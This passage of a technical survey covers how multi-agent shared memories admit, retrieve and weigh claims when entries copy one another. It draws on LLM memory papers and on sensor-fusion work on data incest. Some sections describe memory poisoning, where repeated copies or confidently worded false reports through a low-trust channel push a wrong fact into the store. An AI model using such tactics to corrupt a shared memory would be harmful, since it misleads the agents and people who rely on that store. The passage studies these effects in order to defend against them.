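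In Meng and colleagues' own tests, EquiMem came first in all 48 combinations of memory, debate system and task. In one combination, accuracy on questions that require several documents was 32% without a safeguard, 42% with A-MemGuard and 56% with EquiMem. In one case, EquiMem added 3% to the running time, while A-MemGuard added 94%. It is unclear whether EquiMem would beat the source-type gate, because these tests measured success at tasks rather than how many false and true claims entered the store, and Li and colleagues didn't include EquiMem in their benchmark.

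### Choosing a policy by the cost of its errors

Suppose that admitting a false claim costs F and refusing a true one costs T. If a claim has probability p of being true, admitting it costs (1 − p)F on average and refusing it costs pT. Admitting it is therefore the better choice when:

p / (1 − p) > F / T

The left side is the claim's odds. One forum post gave the 500 limit odds of 7/3, so the team should store it as fact only if a false entry does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missing true one. If the team mistook the four entries for independent reports, it would put the odds at 29.6 and store the limit even if a false entry did 29 times as much harm.

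A check that would settle the question is worth making if it takes less effort than both the expected loss from admitting the claim, (1 − p)F, and the expected loss from refusing it, pT, with all three measured in the same units. With p at 0.7, F at 10 and T at 1, these losses are 3 and 0.7, so the check should take less than 0.7. Looking up the limit in the documentation would usually meet this condition.

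The same approach can rank whole policies if each true answer in the benchmark scores 1, each false answer scores minus c, and no answer scores zero. By the figures in the reader table, the source-type gate is the best of the five policies for all four model families when c is between about 0.5 and 4. When c is lower, admitting more claims can be better. When c is above about 4 to 6, depending on the family, storing nothing is better. The two-source rule never ranks first, because the gate gave readers more true answers and fewer false ones in every family. These limits would shift with the share of misleading labels.

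Human review is another option. Qi and colleagues compared several policies on 120 proposed memories from their own project, which people had labelled.

| Policy | Admitted memories that were unsafe to store | Safe memories admitted without review | Memories sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source and scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |
| Review everything that isn't independent | 3% | 88% | 49% |
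| The researchers' own policy, GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |

Sending every dependent memory to a person was as safe as GovMem and needed less review. Li and colleagues also tested a version of this rule in which nobody reviewed the claims it set aside, and it performed about as badly as the two-source rule. The value of sending dependent memories to a person therefore depends on having a reviewer and on recognising which claims are dependent.

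Review may also save less work than these figures suggest. Qi and colleagues selected 133 doubtful or important memories from the records of outside coding agents, and their reviewers found none safe to admit automatically. Eleven of these memories had passed an automatic verification check, often because the check wrongly counted routine test output as proof.

A system can also make mistakes easier to undo. In *PerMIT* (2026), a rejection freezes a shared entry's promotion, flags the entry and sends the dispute to a panel, but doesn't delete the entry, which limits the harm from a mistaken rejection. Each identity can endorse an entry only once, but four agents that had read the same forum post could still give it four endorsements.

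A store can apply different policies to different claims, depending on the harm an error could cause. A wrong request limit might make a batch job fail, so the team could admit the figure from a single source, with the source attached. A wrong entry about who has administrator rights could let a stranger into the system, so the team should check such entries against the official record each time, however many agents agree.

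## Retrieving entries that do not all share one origin

An entry that passes the admission policy can affect an answer only if a later search returns it. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) points out that similarity search scores each entry regardless of what else is on the list. If A's entry about the request limit ranks high, the restatements by B, C and D will too, because they mean nearly the same thing.

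In one of Feng and Fan's examples, the question is which of Deborah's family and friends have died. An ordinary search returned several entries about her father and one about somebody else's mother, but missed her friend Karlie.

*MemCoRe* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured this crowding in A-MEM, using 5,882 notes from long conversations. Among the top 20 results for a question, 28.2% of note pairs were near-duplicates, and nearly half of the notes needed for the answers never appeared. Crowding may not explain all of those misses, since a search can also miss a note worded very differently from the question. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is worst when the answer depends on a small update, such as a changed request limit, among similar entries.

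Returning more entries helps only partly, because they take up space in the prompt and bring in more irrelevant text. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) replayed long conversations through Mem0 and examined 18 required memories that were never returned. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, so a slightly longer list would still have missed most of them.

Better weighting of the retrieved entries can't make up for one the search missed. Suppose E's search returns the four entries for 500 but not the sixth agent's entry from the provider's documentation. A reader that correctly counts the four as one report would still give 500 a probability of 0.70, rather than the 0.11 it would give with the sixth agent's entry in the prompt.

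### Choosing entries by what is still missing

Feng and Fan's method, MemPursuit, picks each entry based on what the entries already picked lack. Suppose a question asks when a family adopted two pets, Buddy and Toby, and each embedding has only two numbers, the first for Buddy and the second for Toby. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), two entries about Buddy are both (1, 0), and one entry about Toby is (0, 1).

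The search scores an entry by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the question and adding the results. Each Buddy entry scores 0.8 and the Toby entry scores 0.6, so an ordinary search for two entries returns both Buddy entries. MemPursuit picks one Buddy entry and subtracts it from the question, which leaves (−0.2, 0.6). The other Buddy entry scores −0.2 against this remainder and the Toby entry scores 0.6, so MemPursuit picks the Toby entry next. Once it has several entries, it subtracts a weighted average of them and readjusts the weights after each choice.

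With the same store and candidates, this raised accuracy on one benchmark by 7.2 percentage points for lists of ten entries and 5.5 for lists of twenty. Ten entries covered every relevant conversation for 84.5% of questions, up from 77.1%.

But MemPursuit compares the content of entries, not their sources. If E described its live test in the same words as A's entry, MemPursuit would treat E's entry as redundant. It might also skip a correction, since "the limit is 300" and "the limit is 500" probably have very similar embeddings.

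### One entry per source family

In the Memory Echo paper, Li and colleagues propose a method that goes by ancestry instead, Family-Provenance-Authority (FPA). A family is an original entry and everything derived from it. FPA works between the search and the answer, in three stages:

1. **Family:** pick one entry from each family. The others stay in the store but don't reach the model.
2. **Provenance:** exclude entries that a verified correction has superseded.
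3. **Authority:** tell the model to prefer verified facts, then check its draft against them. The check can replace the draft with a short passage from the verified evidence.

Suppose the store holds the four entries that give the limit as 500 and a verified notice that the provider has cut it to 300. The first stage keeps one of the four entries, the second removes that entry, and the third directs the model to the notice.

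To pick a family's entry, FPA gives each candidate a score:

score = retrieval score + 0.35 × confidence + 0.80 × source reliability − 0.18 × ln(1 + writes + retrievals) − 4 × superseded

The last term is 1 for a superseded entry and 0 otherwise. Its penalty is so large that a superseded entry should score highest in its family only if all the others are superseded too. Frequent use also lowers the score slightly, by about 0.46 after twelve writes and retrievals.

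Li and colleagues compared FPA with three other methods for choosing up to five entries from the same retrieved candidates. Budget penalizes an old claim whose entries take up too much of the list. CRAG-M grades each entry's relevance, confidence and source, and PairLR learns to rank corrections above old claims. The table covers 1,520 answers from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6.

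| Method | DeepSeek, correct | DeepSeek, repeated the old answer | Kimi, correct | Kimi, repeated the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 82.5% | 10.6% | 78.2% | 10.8% |
| Budget | 86.1% | 5.9% | 84.7% | 7.5% |
| CRAG-M | 85.5% | 5.9% | 84.2% | 6.4% |
| PairLR | 86.1% | 5.8% | 84.5% | 6.8% |
| FPA | 92.0% | 2.8% | 91.6% | 3.8% |

The averages appear to mix histories with and without write-back, so they understate FPA's effect on histories with write-back. In those histories, FPA must have raised DeepSeek's accuracy from about 67% to at least 84%.

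However, the benchmark helped FPA a great deal by supplying correct family labels and inserting the right answer into the store as a verified correction. With both models, FPA scored 100% on A-MEM and Mem0, where its final check could often return a short verified passage. On the other two memory systems, FPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy by only about 2 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from processing the answer rather than choosing better entries.

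### Which stage does the work

The researchers also tested parts of FPA with DeepSeek:

| Stages in use | Correct | Repeated the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| Family only | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Provenance only | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Family and provenance | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Family, provenance and the instruction to prefer verified facts | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| All of these and the final check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

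Limiting each family to one entry lowered accuracy by 17 points and barely reduced the number of old answers. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to lost context. The drop is still surprising because the correction belongs to a different family from the old claim and should have stayed among the retrieved entries. Excluding superseded entries nearly eliminated the old answers, but accuracy rose only when the model also had verified evidence to follow. The researchers didn't test that third stage alone, so it might have produced most of the gain without the other two.

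In a separate test of source quality, FPA made little difference when the records were complete (60.4% correct without it, 62.9% with it) or when the family labels contained errors (59.9% and 63.0%). When the correction was missing or unreliable, accuracy fell from 37.8% without FPA to 21.2% with it. FPA still withheld old entries, but it had nothing reliable to replace them with. A safer version would exclude an old entry only after confirming that its replacement is in the list. The paper's diagram includes a fallback for such cases, but the experiments didn't use it.

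FPA also lowers accuracy when there is no old claim to suppress. On travel planning, where no answer had repeated an old claim, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 69.0%. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.0% on shopping tasks and from 58.5% to 85.0% on medical questions, where answers had often repeated old claims.

### Learning which entries belong together

Lin and colleagues take another approach in Correlation-Aware Memory Arbitration (CAMA), which learns to group entries for each question:

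1. Retrieve ten entries.
2. Divide each entry among up to six slots, each representing one underlying piece of evidence. An entry's shares add up to 1. Recorded parent links push related entries towards the same slot but don't force them into it.
3. Estimate how many distinct sources the entries represent.
4. Average the support for each possible answer within each slot, then combine the slots according to their estimated reliability.
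5. Search again with a new query, trace an entry to its parent, or stop.

To count sources, CAMA takes the largest share that any entry has in each slot, then divides these values by their total so that they add up to 1. If the results are p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

effective count = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Suppose CAMA gives each of the four entries from the forum post a 0.9 share in slot 1 and a 0.1 share in slot 2, and gives the documentation entry the reverse.

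| Entries retrieved | Largest share in slot 1 | Largest share in slot 2 | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from the forum post | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| The same four and the documentation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.00 |
| Four from the forum post, one of them wrongly given 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.92 |

More copies with the same shares wouldn't change the count, because only the largest share matters. But for the same reason, one badly grouped restatement can make one source count as almost two. If CAMA had no basis for grouping the entries and split each one equally across all six slots, the formula would return 6, its highest possible value. CAMA calculates its confidence in the grouping and uses it when choosing what to do next, but the rule for whether it may stop early checks only the effective count and how strongly the evidence favors one answer.

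This count also differs from the effective number of reports because it measures how evenly the entries cover the slots, not how much evidence they provide.

Averaging within slots has a similar weakness. Here, an entry's support for 500 is 1 if it gives that figure and −1 if it contradicts it. In the second row of the table, slot 2 should reflect the documentation and score close to −1. But the four copies each have a 0.1 share in it, so its average is (0.4 − 0.9) / (0.4 + 0.9), or −0.38. With nine copies, which together with the documentation would fill the list of ten, the average would be zero. Copies can therefore still cancel out a better source if the grouping gives each of them even a small share in that source's slot.

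CAMA learns from questions with known answers when to search again. It gets a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a small penalty for each extra search or trace, up to a limit of three. A new search might find the documentation that E's first search missed. Tracing might show that D's note came from A's entry, which should lower the count.

### Results and cost

Lin and colleagues added copies and independent entries to three memory benchmarks, then tested CAMA on them. The table gives the results on one benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek V4 Flash. HippoRAG organizes memories as a graph, and MADAM-RAG has several agents discuss conflicting evidence.

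| Method | Overall score | Right when copies of a wrong answer outnumber the right evidence | Answers that change when copies are added | Right when the first search missed a source | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 51.3 | 38.7% | 41.2% | 5.3% | 3,200 |
| Majority vote | 51.8 | 33.5% | 44.8% | 4.9% | 12,800 |
| HippoRAG | 57.7 | 46.8% | 27.4% | 9.8% | 5,900 |
| MADAM-RAG | 63.4 | 60.7% | 15.3% | 14.1% | 28,900 |
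| CAMA | 67.3 | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% | 14,600 |

CAMA also came first on the other two benchmarks and with a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. The majority vote result is hard to interpret. The paper describes the vote as counting entries, but a strict count should pick the wrong answer whenever copies of it outnumber the right evidence, and this vote was right a third of the time. It also used five model calls per question, so it may have been a vote among five generated answers instead.

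The researchers then removed one part of CAMA at a time:

| Part removed | Overall score | Right when outnumbered | Answers changed by copies | Right when the first search missed a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 71.2% | 7.8% | 36.2% |
| Grouping into slots | 58.4 | 48.2% | 32.7% | 28.9% |
| Parent links as a guide to grouping | 64.4 | 63.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |
| Searching again | 63.8 | 66.7% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
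| Tracing parents | 62.5 | 64.8% | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| Learned choice of the next step | 64.7 | 65.9% | 11.4% | 22.7% |

Grouping provides most of the protection against copies. Searching again matters most on questions where the first search missed a source. Without new searches, CAMA got 15.3% of these questions right, about the same as MADAM-RAG, which fits the point that weighting can't replace a missing entry. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

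CAMA makes an average of 4.2 model calls per question, compared with one for ordinary retrieval, and takes 3.7 times as long. For every thousand tokens used beyond what ordinary retrieval needs, HippoRAG gains about 2.4 points and CAMA about 1.4. Lin and colleagues report gains of 1.08 points for HippoRAG and 1.10 for CAMA per thousand tokens, because they divide by all the tokens used, including those ordinary retrieval would need. A team might therefore reserve CAMA for questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

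The results also depend on unusually good records of ancestry. The researchers made the copies by paraphrasing and summarizing existing entries, and recorded a parent link for each one. They treated added entries from distinct sources as independent. During training, CAMA learned which entries belong together from the same kind of records. When it grouped entries without using the parent links, its score fell by only 2.9 points, but it could still trace parents in that test. The experiments therefore don't show how CAMA would perform with agents that declare no parents, like the Qwen agents that Li and colleagues tested in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark.

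### Fixed families or learned groups

Fixed families are easier to audit because anyone can follow the links to see why the system treated two entries as one source, and correct a wrong link. FPA assumes that each entry belongs to one family, but a summary may draw on several sources. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a strict rule for such cases: two entries count as independent only if each has at least one known root source and they share none. A summary of the forum post and E's live test would therefore not be independent of either. If the summary came first on the list, the rule would exclude both originals, so a system should add single-source entries first.

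The main drawback of fixed families is lost detail. Suppose one agent stores the standard request limit from the provider's pricing page, and another stores the page's lower limit for European customers. If retrieval returns one entry per family, a job running in Europe might get only the standard limit.

CAMA can keep both entries by putting them in different slots, but its grouping mistakes are harder to notice. Its output shows which slots led to its answer, but checking whether those slots match the real sources requires records of each entry's ancestry. The rule Bara tested, which grouped reports by wording, made many such mistakes that its output would not have revealed.

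*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two grouping errors. The first is mistaking a restatement for a new observation, which counts evidence twice. The second is mistaking a new observation for a restatement, which discards evidence. In retrieval, the second error is usually worse. A restatement treated as new wastes one place on the list, but an independent entry treated as a restatement may never reach the model. For instance, if a system built its families from the read log, E's live test would join the forum post's family, and FPA might leave out the team's best evidence. A builder should therefore keep entries separate when their grouping is in doubt and the system is choosing what to retrieve, but group them when it is counting sources.

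If a store has reliable parent links, fixed families are the better default, provided that a family can take a second place in the results when another of its entries adds something new. A rule like MemPursuit's could choose that entry, and a label naming the common source would let the next step count both entries as one source. Neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested this combination. Learned grouping is more useful for entries with no recorded origin, but a team should first test it on some of its own entries whose origin it knows.

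With either method, the search has to reach beyond the largest family. If restatements of the forum post fill the candidate list, choosing one entry per family leaves E with a single entry. The system can instead continue down the ranking until it finds, say, five families. When the missing entry ranks very low, as in the Mem0 replay, a differently worded query may find it sooner.

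## Combining agreeing entries into one judgement

Once a search returns entries from several sources, E has to combine them into one answer and decide how confident to be. Engineers faced this task long before language-model agents existed, in sensor networks that track aircraft or vehicles. Each station in such a network merges its own measurements with its neighbours' estimates, so an estimate can travel round the network and return to the station that sent it, which then merges it as if it were new.

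*Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa, 2003) uses "data incest" to mean the repeated use of identical information as if it were independent. *Data incest removal in a survivable estimation fusion architecture* (McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy, 2003) addresses its removal, and *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare* (McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy, 2005) studies the communication delays that cause it.

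*Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy and Poor, 2013) gives the example of a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner reads the rating, visits the restaurant and, partly influenced by what they read, also posts a poor rating. The first diner takes this as confirmation and posts another poor rating.

### An estimate that comes back to its sender

Suppose two agents have copied the same estimate of how long a job takes, with an error variance of 4 (a typical error of two minutes). They exchange estimates, and each merges the other's with its own as if the two were independent. For independent estimates, the inverses of the variances add up:

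1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the new variance is 2

If they exchange again, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the variance falls to 1. The typical error now appears to be one minute instead of two, although nobody has timed the job again. Each further exchange halves the variance, but the estimate doesn't change. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, works through a version where the agents take turns and the variance falls to a thirteenth of its original value after five messages.

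The false confidence leads an agent to give new evidence too little weight. Suppose an agent times the job, and the measurement has an error variance of 4. The old estimate's true error variance is also 4, so the measurement should get half the weight. But the agent believes the old estimate's variance is 1, so it gives the measurement only a fifth.

One way to avoid counting the same data twice is to remove the extra route it travels. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the sensor-tracking library Stone Soup, simulates a sensor whose data reaches the main station both directly and through another station. The main station reports less uncertainty than it does without the second route, even though the sensors supply the same measurements in both cases. Removing one link solves the problem. In a shared memory, the equivalent would be to stop agents from reading some of one another's entries,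 which would remove much of the benefit of sharing.

Stations can also send only what is new. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, they exchange the difference between a measurement and what they expected, rather than their full estimates. Similarly, an agent could store its own observation and leave out the figure it had read.

If the agents know what they share, they can subtract it. Suppose one of the two agents has timed the job and correctly reduced its variance to 2, while the other still has the original estimate with a variance of 4. The formula that Li gives for this case counts the shared estimate once:

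1/2 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so the merged variance is 2

Without the subtraction, the merged variance would be 1.33, which is too low. But to do the subtraction, the agents need a record of what they share, and they often don't have one.

### Merging without knowing what is shared

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for such cases in 1997, called covariance intersection. If two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single number have variances P₁ and P₂, the method chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates the merged variance P and estimate x:

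1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × [w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂]

The weights add up to 1, so the method never counts both pieces of evidence in full. If both variances are 4, the first line gives 1/4 for any w, so the merged variance is 4.

| Exchanges | Variance when merged as independent | Variance with covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
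| 10 | 0.004 | 4 |

If neither input understates its own error, an estimate merged by covariance intersection won't either, however strongly the two are correlated. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains the method's name using position estimates, whose uncertainty forms an ellipse. If the correlation is known, the ellipse of the best merged estimate lies inside the overlap of the two original ellipses. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that contains the whole overlap, so it is large enough whatever the correlation.

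Covariance intersection understates confidence when the estimates really are independent. Two independent estimates with a variance of 4 should merge to a variance of 2, and ten should merge to 0.4, but the method reports 4 in both cases. If the weights are equal, the merged estimate is still the ordinary average, so the agent doesn't lose accuracy at this step. But because the reported variance is too high, the agent will give the average too little weight against later evidence. *Inverse Covariance Intersection* (Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, 2017) describes the method as sometimes too conservative and discusses a less conservative alternative.

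For a single number, covariance intersection never gives a smaller variance than the better of its two inputs. It helps more when the inputs are precise about different things. Suppose one station locates a vehicle with a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another station has the reverse. With equal weights, the merged variance is 1.8 in both directions. If the stations' errors were known to be independent, they could be combined to give a variance of 0.9. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this extra variance as deliberate.

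Li also describes a version for partly independent estimates. It divides each variance into a part that may be shared and a part known to be independent, and applies the caution only to the first part. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 4, of which at most 1 may be shared and 3 is independent. With equal weights, the method doubles the part that may be shared, which raises each variance to 2 + 3 = 5. It then merges the two estimates as independent, giving a variance of 2.5. The effective-number formula gives the same result when the shared part is exactly the same error in both estimates.

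E can apply the same caution to a yes-or-no claim by raising each report's likelihood ratio to a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplying the results. The four entries from the forum post, each with a ratio of 7/3, then give 7/3 together and a probability of 0.70, as they should. But if E also has a live test that is right 90% of the time and supports the same figure, multiplying the post's ratio by the test's gives a probability of 0.95, whereas the cautious rule can't go above 0.90. E knows that the test and the post are separate, so it should multiply their ratios and use the cautious rule only for entries within each source's family.

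### Rival rules for reports from one source

Shao and colleagues measured how far different rules fall short when the right answer is known exactly. In each of their cases, two independent sources read a hidden yes-or-no fact, sometimes wrongly. Each source then produces three reports of its reading, and any of these reports can misstate it.

Each report is right 65% of the time, while the dependence varies. Dependence is the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are correct. At 0, the source is always right and all errors arise in the reports, so the reports are independent. At 1, the reports copy the source perfectly, so all errors come from the source.

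Because the researchers set these probabilities, they could calculate exactly how much evidence three agreeing reports provide. The weight in the table is the number of independent reports that would provide as much evidence. The last column gives the probability that the three reports are right if the odds were even beforehand.

| Dependence | How often the source is right | How often a report misstates its source | Weight of three agreeing reports | Probability that they are right |
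|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 0.65 |

At a dependence of 0.3, a second agreeing report adds 0.53 and a third only 0.18. After the third, the probability is close to 0.75, the source's own reliability, so further reports can add very little. If one of the three reports disagrees with the other two, it cancels one of them, and the source counts as exactly one report at any dependence below 1.

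The researchers then compared several rules with the exact answer:

- **Count every report:** treat all six as independent.
- **Keep the earliest:** use only each source's earliest report.
- **One vote per source:** take the majority of each source's three reports and count it once.
- **Discount by overlap:** reduce each report's weight according to how many others share its source. With the setting tested, each report counts as a fifth.
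- **Remove identical sentences:** keep one copy of each sentence, whichever source it came from.

The error in the next table is the average squared difference between the rule's probability and the exact one.

| Rule | Weight of three agreeing reports | Error at 0 | Error at 0.3 | Error at 0.6 | Error at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 3 | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Keep the earliest | 1 | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
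| One vote per source | 1 | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Discount by overlap | 0.6 | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |
| Remove identical sentences | About 1.7 | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |

An error of 0.0447 corresponds to a typical miss of 21 percentage points, and an error of 0.0012 to about 3 points. Counting every report is perfect when the reports are independent and worst when they are copies. The two rules that count each source once are perfect for copies and get worse as the reports become more independent.

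Giving each source one vote works better than keeping only its earliest report at every level of dependence below full. When a source's reports split two to one, keeping the earliest picks the minority view a third of the time. It also lets whoever writes first decide which view is attributed to the source. The two rules give the same answer when all of a source's reports agree, as the four entries about the request limit do.

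Discounting by overlap gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report, which is wrong however dependent the reports are. A milder discount would fix this. For example, if each report counted as a third, three copies would together count as one. The researchers adapted this rule from another system, so the result doesn't test that system.

The rule of removing identical sentences failed in two ways. When all the reports used the same wording, it merged reports from separate sources, and its error when the sources were independent rose to 0.0685. When every report was worded differently, it removed nothing and counted all six.

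One vote per source is therefore a sensible default for a store full of restatements. It loses some evidence when agents have separately interpreted a difficult document, but even at a dependence of 0.3, its error is about half that of counting every entry.

### What happens when a model follows the rule

A system can apply such a rule in code or as an instruction in the model's prompt. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence, with four closed models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). The prompt gave each report's source, how often sources and reports are right, and the level of dependence. The model had to give the probability that the fact was true.

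Each model answered every case with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and count it once. The gain is the model's error without the instruction minus its error with it, so a negative gain means the instruction increased the model's error.

| Model | Measure | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Error without the instruction | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
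| | Gain | −0.0440 | −0.0228 | −0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Error without the instruction | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Gain | −0.0441 | −0.0230 | −0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Error without the instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| | Gain | −0.0295 | −0.0066 | 0.0095 | 0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Error without the instruction | 0.0789 | 0.0473 | 0.0426 | 0.0293 |
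| | Gain | 0.0140 | 0.0022 | 0.0047 | 0.0030 |

Opus and Sol already gave almost exactly the right probability, so the instruction could only make their answers worse. They followed it in every case and reproduced the rule's error. When the reports were independent, they discarded four good reports out of six.

Haiku overcounted three agreeing reports when they were fully dependent, giving them a weight of 2.9 instead of 1. The instruction removed nearly all of that error. Haiku also overcounted slightly when the reports were independent, giving them a weight of 3.9 instead of 3, but the instruction replaced that small error with a larger one. Across an equal mix of the four dependence levels, the instruction's average gain would have been almost nothing, about 0.001.

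Luna, by contrast, gave the reports too little weight, and in about half of the cases it repeated the starting probability from the prompt. At a dependence of 0, it matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability anyway. The instruction still improved Luna's answers at this level by moving them towards the truth. Its gains at the other levels could be due to chance.

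At a dependence of 0, the two models that always obeyed lost the most, and the only model to gain hardly ever obeyed. A builder who checked only for obedience would therefore rank these models backwards.

Opus and Sol used low reasoning, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the comparison isn't purely between models. Two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, resembled Haiku at full dependence. Qwen gave three agreeing reports a weight of 3.4 and Gemma gave them 5.5. The instruction reduced their errors by 0.078 and 0.043, respectively.

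The researchers tried two gentler changes to the prompt. One was a note that copies add no support, that separate reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four closed models (the worst result was −0.0002), but it helped less than the instruction where help was most needed. At full dependence, Haiku gained 0.003 with the note and 0.030 with the instruction.

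The other change grouped the reports under their sources without any instruction. On average, it made little difference to the closed models. At full dependence, it reduced Qwen's error by 0.035 but increased Gemma's by 0.082.

Opus and Sol also handled rewording well. When the researchers replaced a report with either a copy or a paraphrase of another and labelled its origin, the two models treated both versions almost identically. When the replacement was a new report from the same source, they changed their answers by the right amount.

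In all these tests, the prompt gave the exact dependence. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, the prompt described it only as low, moderate, high or very high. It still gave the 65% chance that a single report is right, but no longer gave how often a source is right or how often a report misstates its source. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. Their weights stayed fairly close to the right ones, at 1.86 for Opus and 1.71 for Sol when the dependence was 0.3. Even a rough description therefore seems useful to a strong model, though this experiment does not show how well Opus or Sol would do without one.

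### Deciding whether to use the instruction

Shao and colleagues propose two ways to decide. If the system can estimate how reliable its sources are and how strongly their reports depend on one another, the tester can work from those estimates:

1. Generate artificial cases from the estimates and calculate each rule's error. This takes no model calls and shows which rules are worth trying.
2. Run the model on the cases without the instruction, in the answer format that the real system uses. The resulting error is the most that any instruction could remove.
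3. Run the model on the same cases with the instruction, and calculate the gain at each level of dependence. For a single figure, weight the levels by how common they are in the store.
4. Set the smallest gain that would justify the instruction's extra cost in tokens. Adopt the instruction only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above it.

If nobody knows how the entries depend on one another, the tester needs real questions with known answers. The model gives a probability for each claim with and without the instruction, and the tester computes the Brier score, which is the squared distance of that probability from 1 if the claim is true or from 0 if it is false. The average difference between the two sets of scores estimates the same gain without requiring the exact probabilities. If the system gives only decisions, the tester can compare error rates instead.

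This second method needs more questions, because a better probability often gets a worse score on a single question. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 0.7, and the instruction moves the model's answer from 0.9 to 0.7. The score gets worse by 0.08 if the claim is true, which happens 70% of the time, and improves by 0.32 if the claim is false. The average improvement is 0.04.

The result applies to one model with one prompt and one answer format. When the researchers told Haiku to give only its answer, its replies shrank from about 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact answer fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. A team should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, and periodically otherwise, since a provider can change a model without notice. The test is cheap, since the researchers' full set of 14,400 requests cost between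 $0.43 and $80 per model and a basic test needs fewer than half as many.

For the request limit, a team might not need the instruction. If the store records that the four entries share a root source, the system can merge them before they reach the model, so the model can't overcount them. The instruction is more useful when a family's entries each contain different details and the model has to read them all.

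### Limiting trust by source

After counting each source once, a system still has to decide how far to trust it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each new report has a reliability between 0 and 1, which determines how far it moves the probabilities.

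At first, a model judged this reliability from the wording, with confident statements scoring high and hedged ones low. Anyone who writes an entry can exploit that. A false claim that a team had switched databases, phrased as "confirmed" and "verified", received an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore added a cap based on where the report came from:

reliability = the lower of the source's trust and the wording's score

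A hedge can still lower an entry's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the source's level. To test the cap, Singh simulated a store in which four trusted reports supported a true value, then added false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials.

| Rule | 1 false report | 3 false reports | 10 false reports | 50 false reports |
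|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Take the majority of entries | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cap trust by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap resisted any number of false reports as long as the channel's trust was no higher than 0.5, and began to fail at about 0.55. This follows from the update rule. With two possible values, a report that is right half of the time is no evidence either way, and one that is right less often is evidence against its own claim. Above 0.5, each report adds a little support for its claim, so enough false reports will outweigh the trusted ones. If each of the four trusted reports is right 90% of the time, 44 false reports with a trust of 0.55 would outweigh them.

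A system therefore still needs to count sources even if it uses the cap. The forum post in the request-limit example is right 70% of the time, so capping each of its four entries at 0.7 would still raise E's confidence to 0.967. The safe level for the cap also depends on the number of possible values. In Singh's update formula, a report counts in favor of its claim whenever its reliability exceeds one divided by that number. With five possible request limits, even a source with a trust of 0.3 could get its claim accepted through repetition. A system needs to merge the copies before applying the cap.

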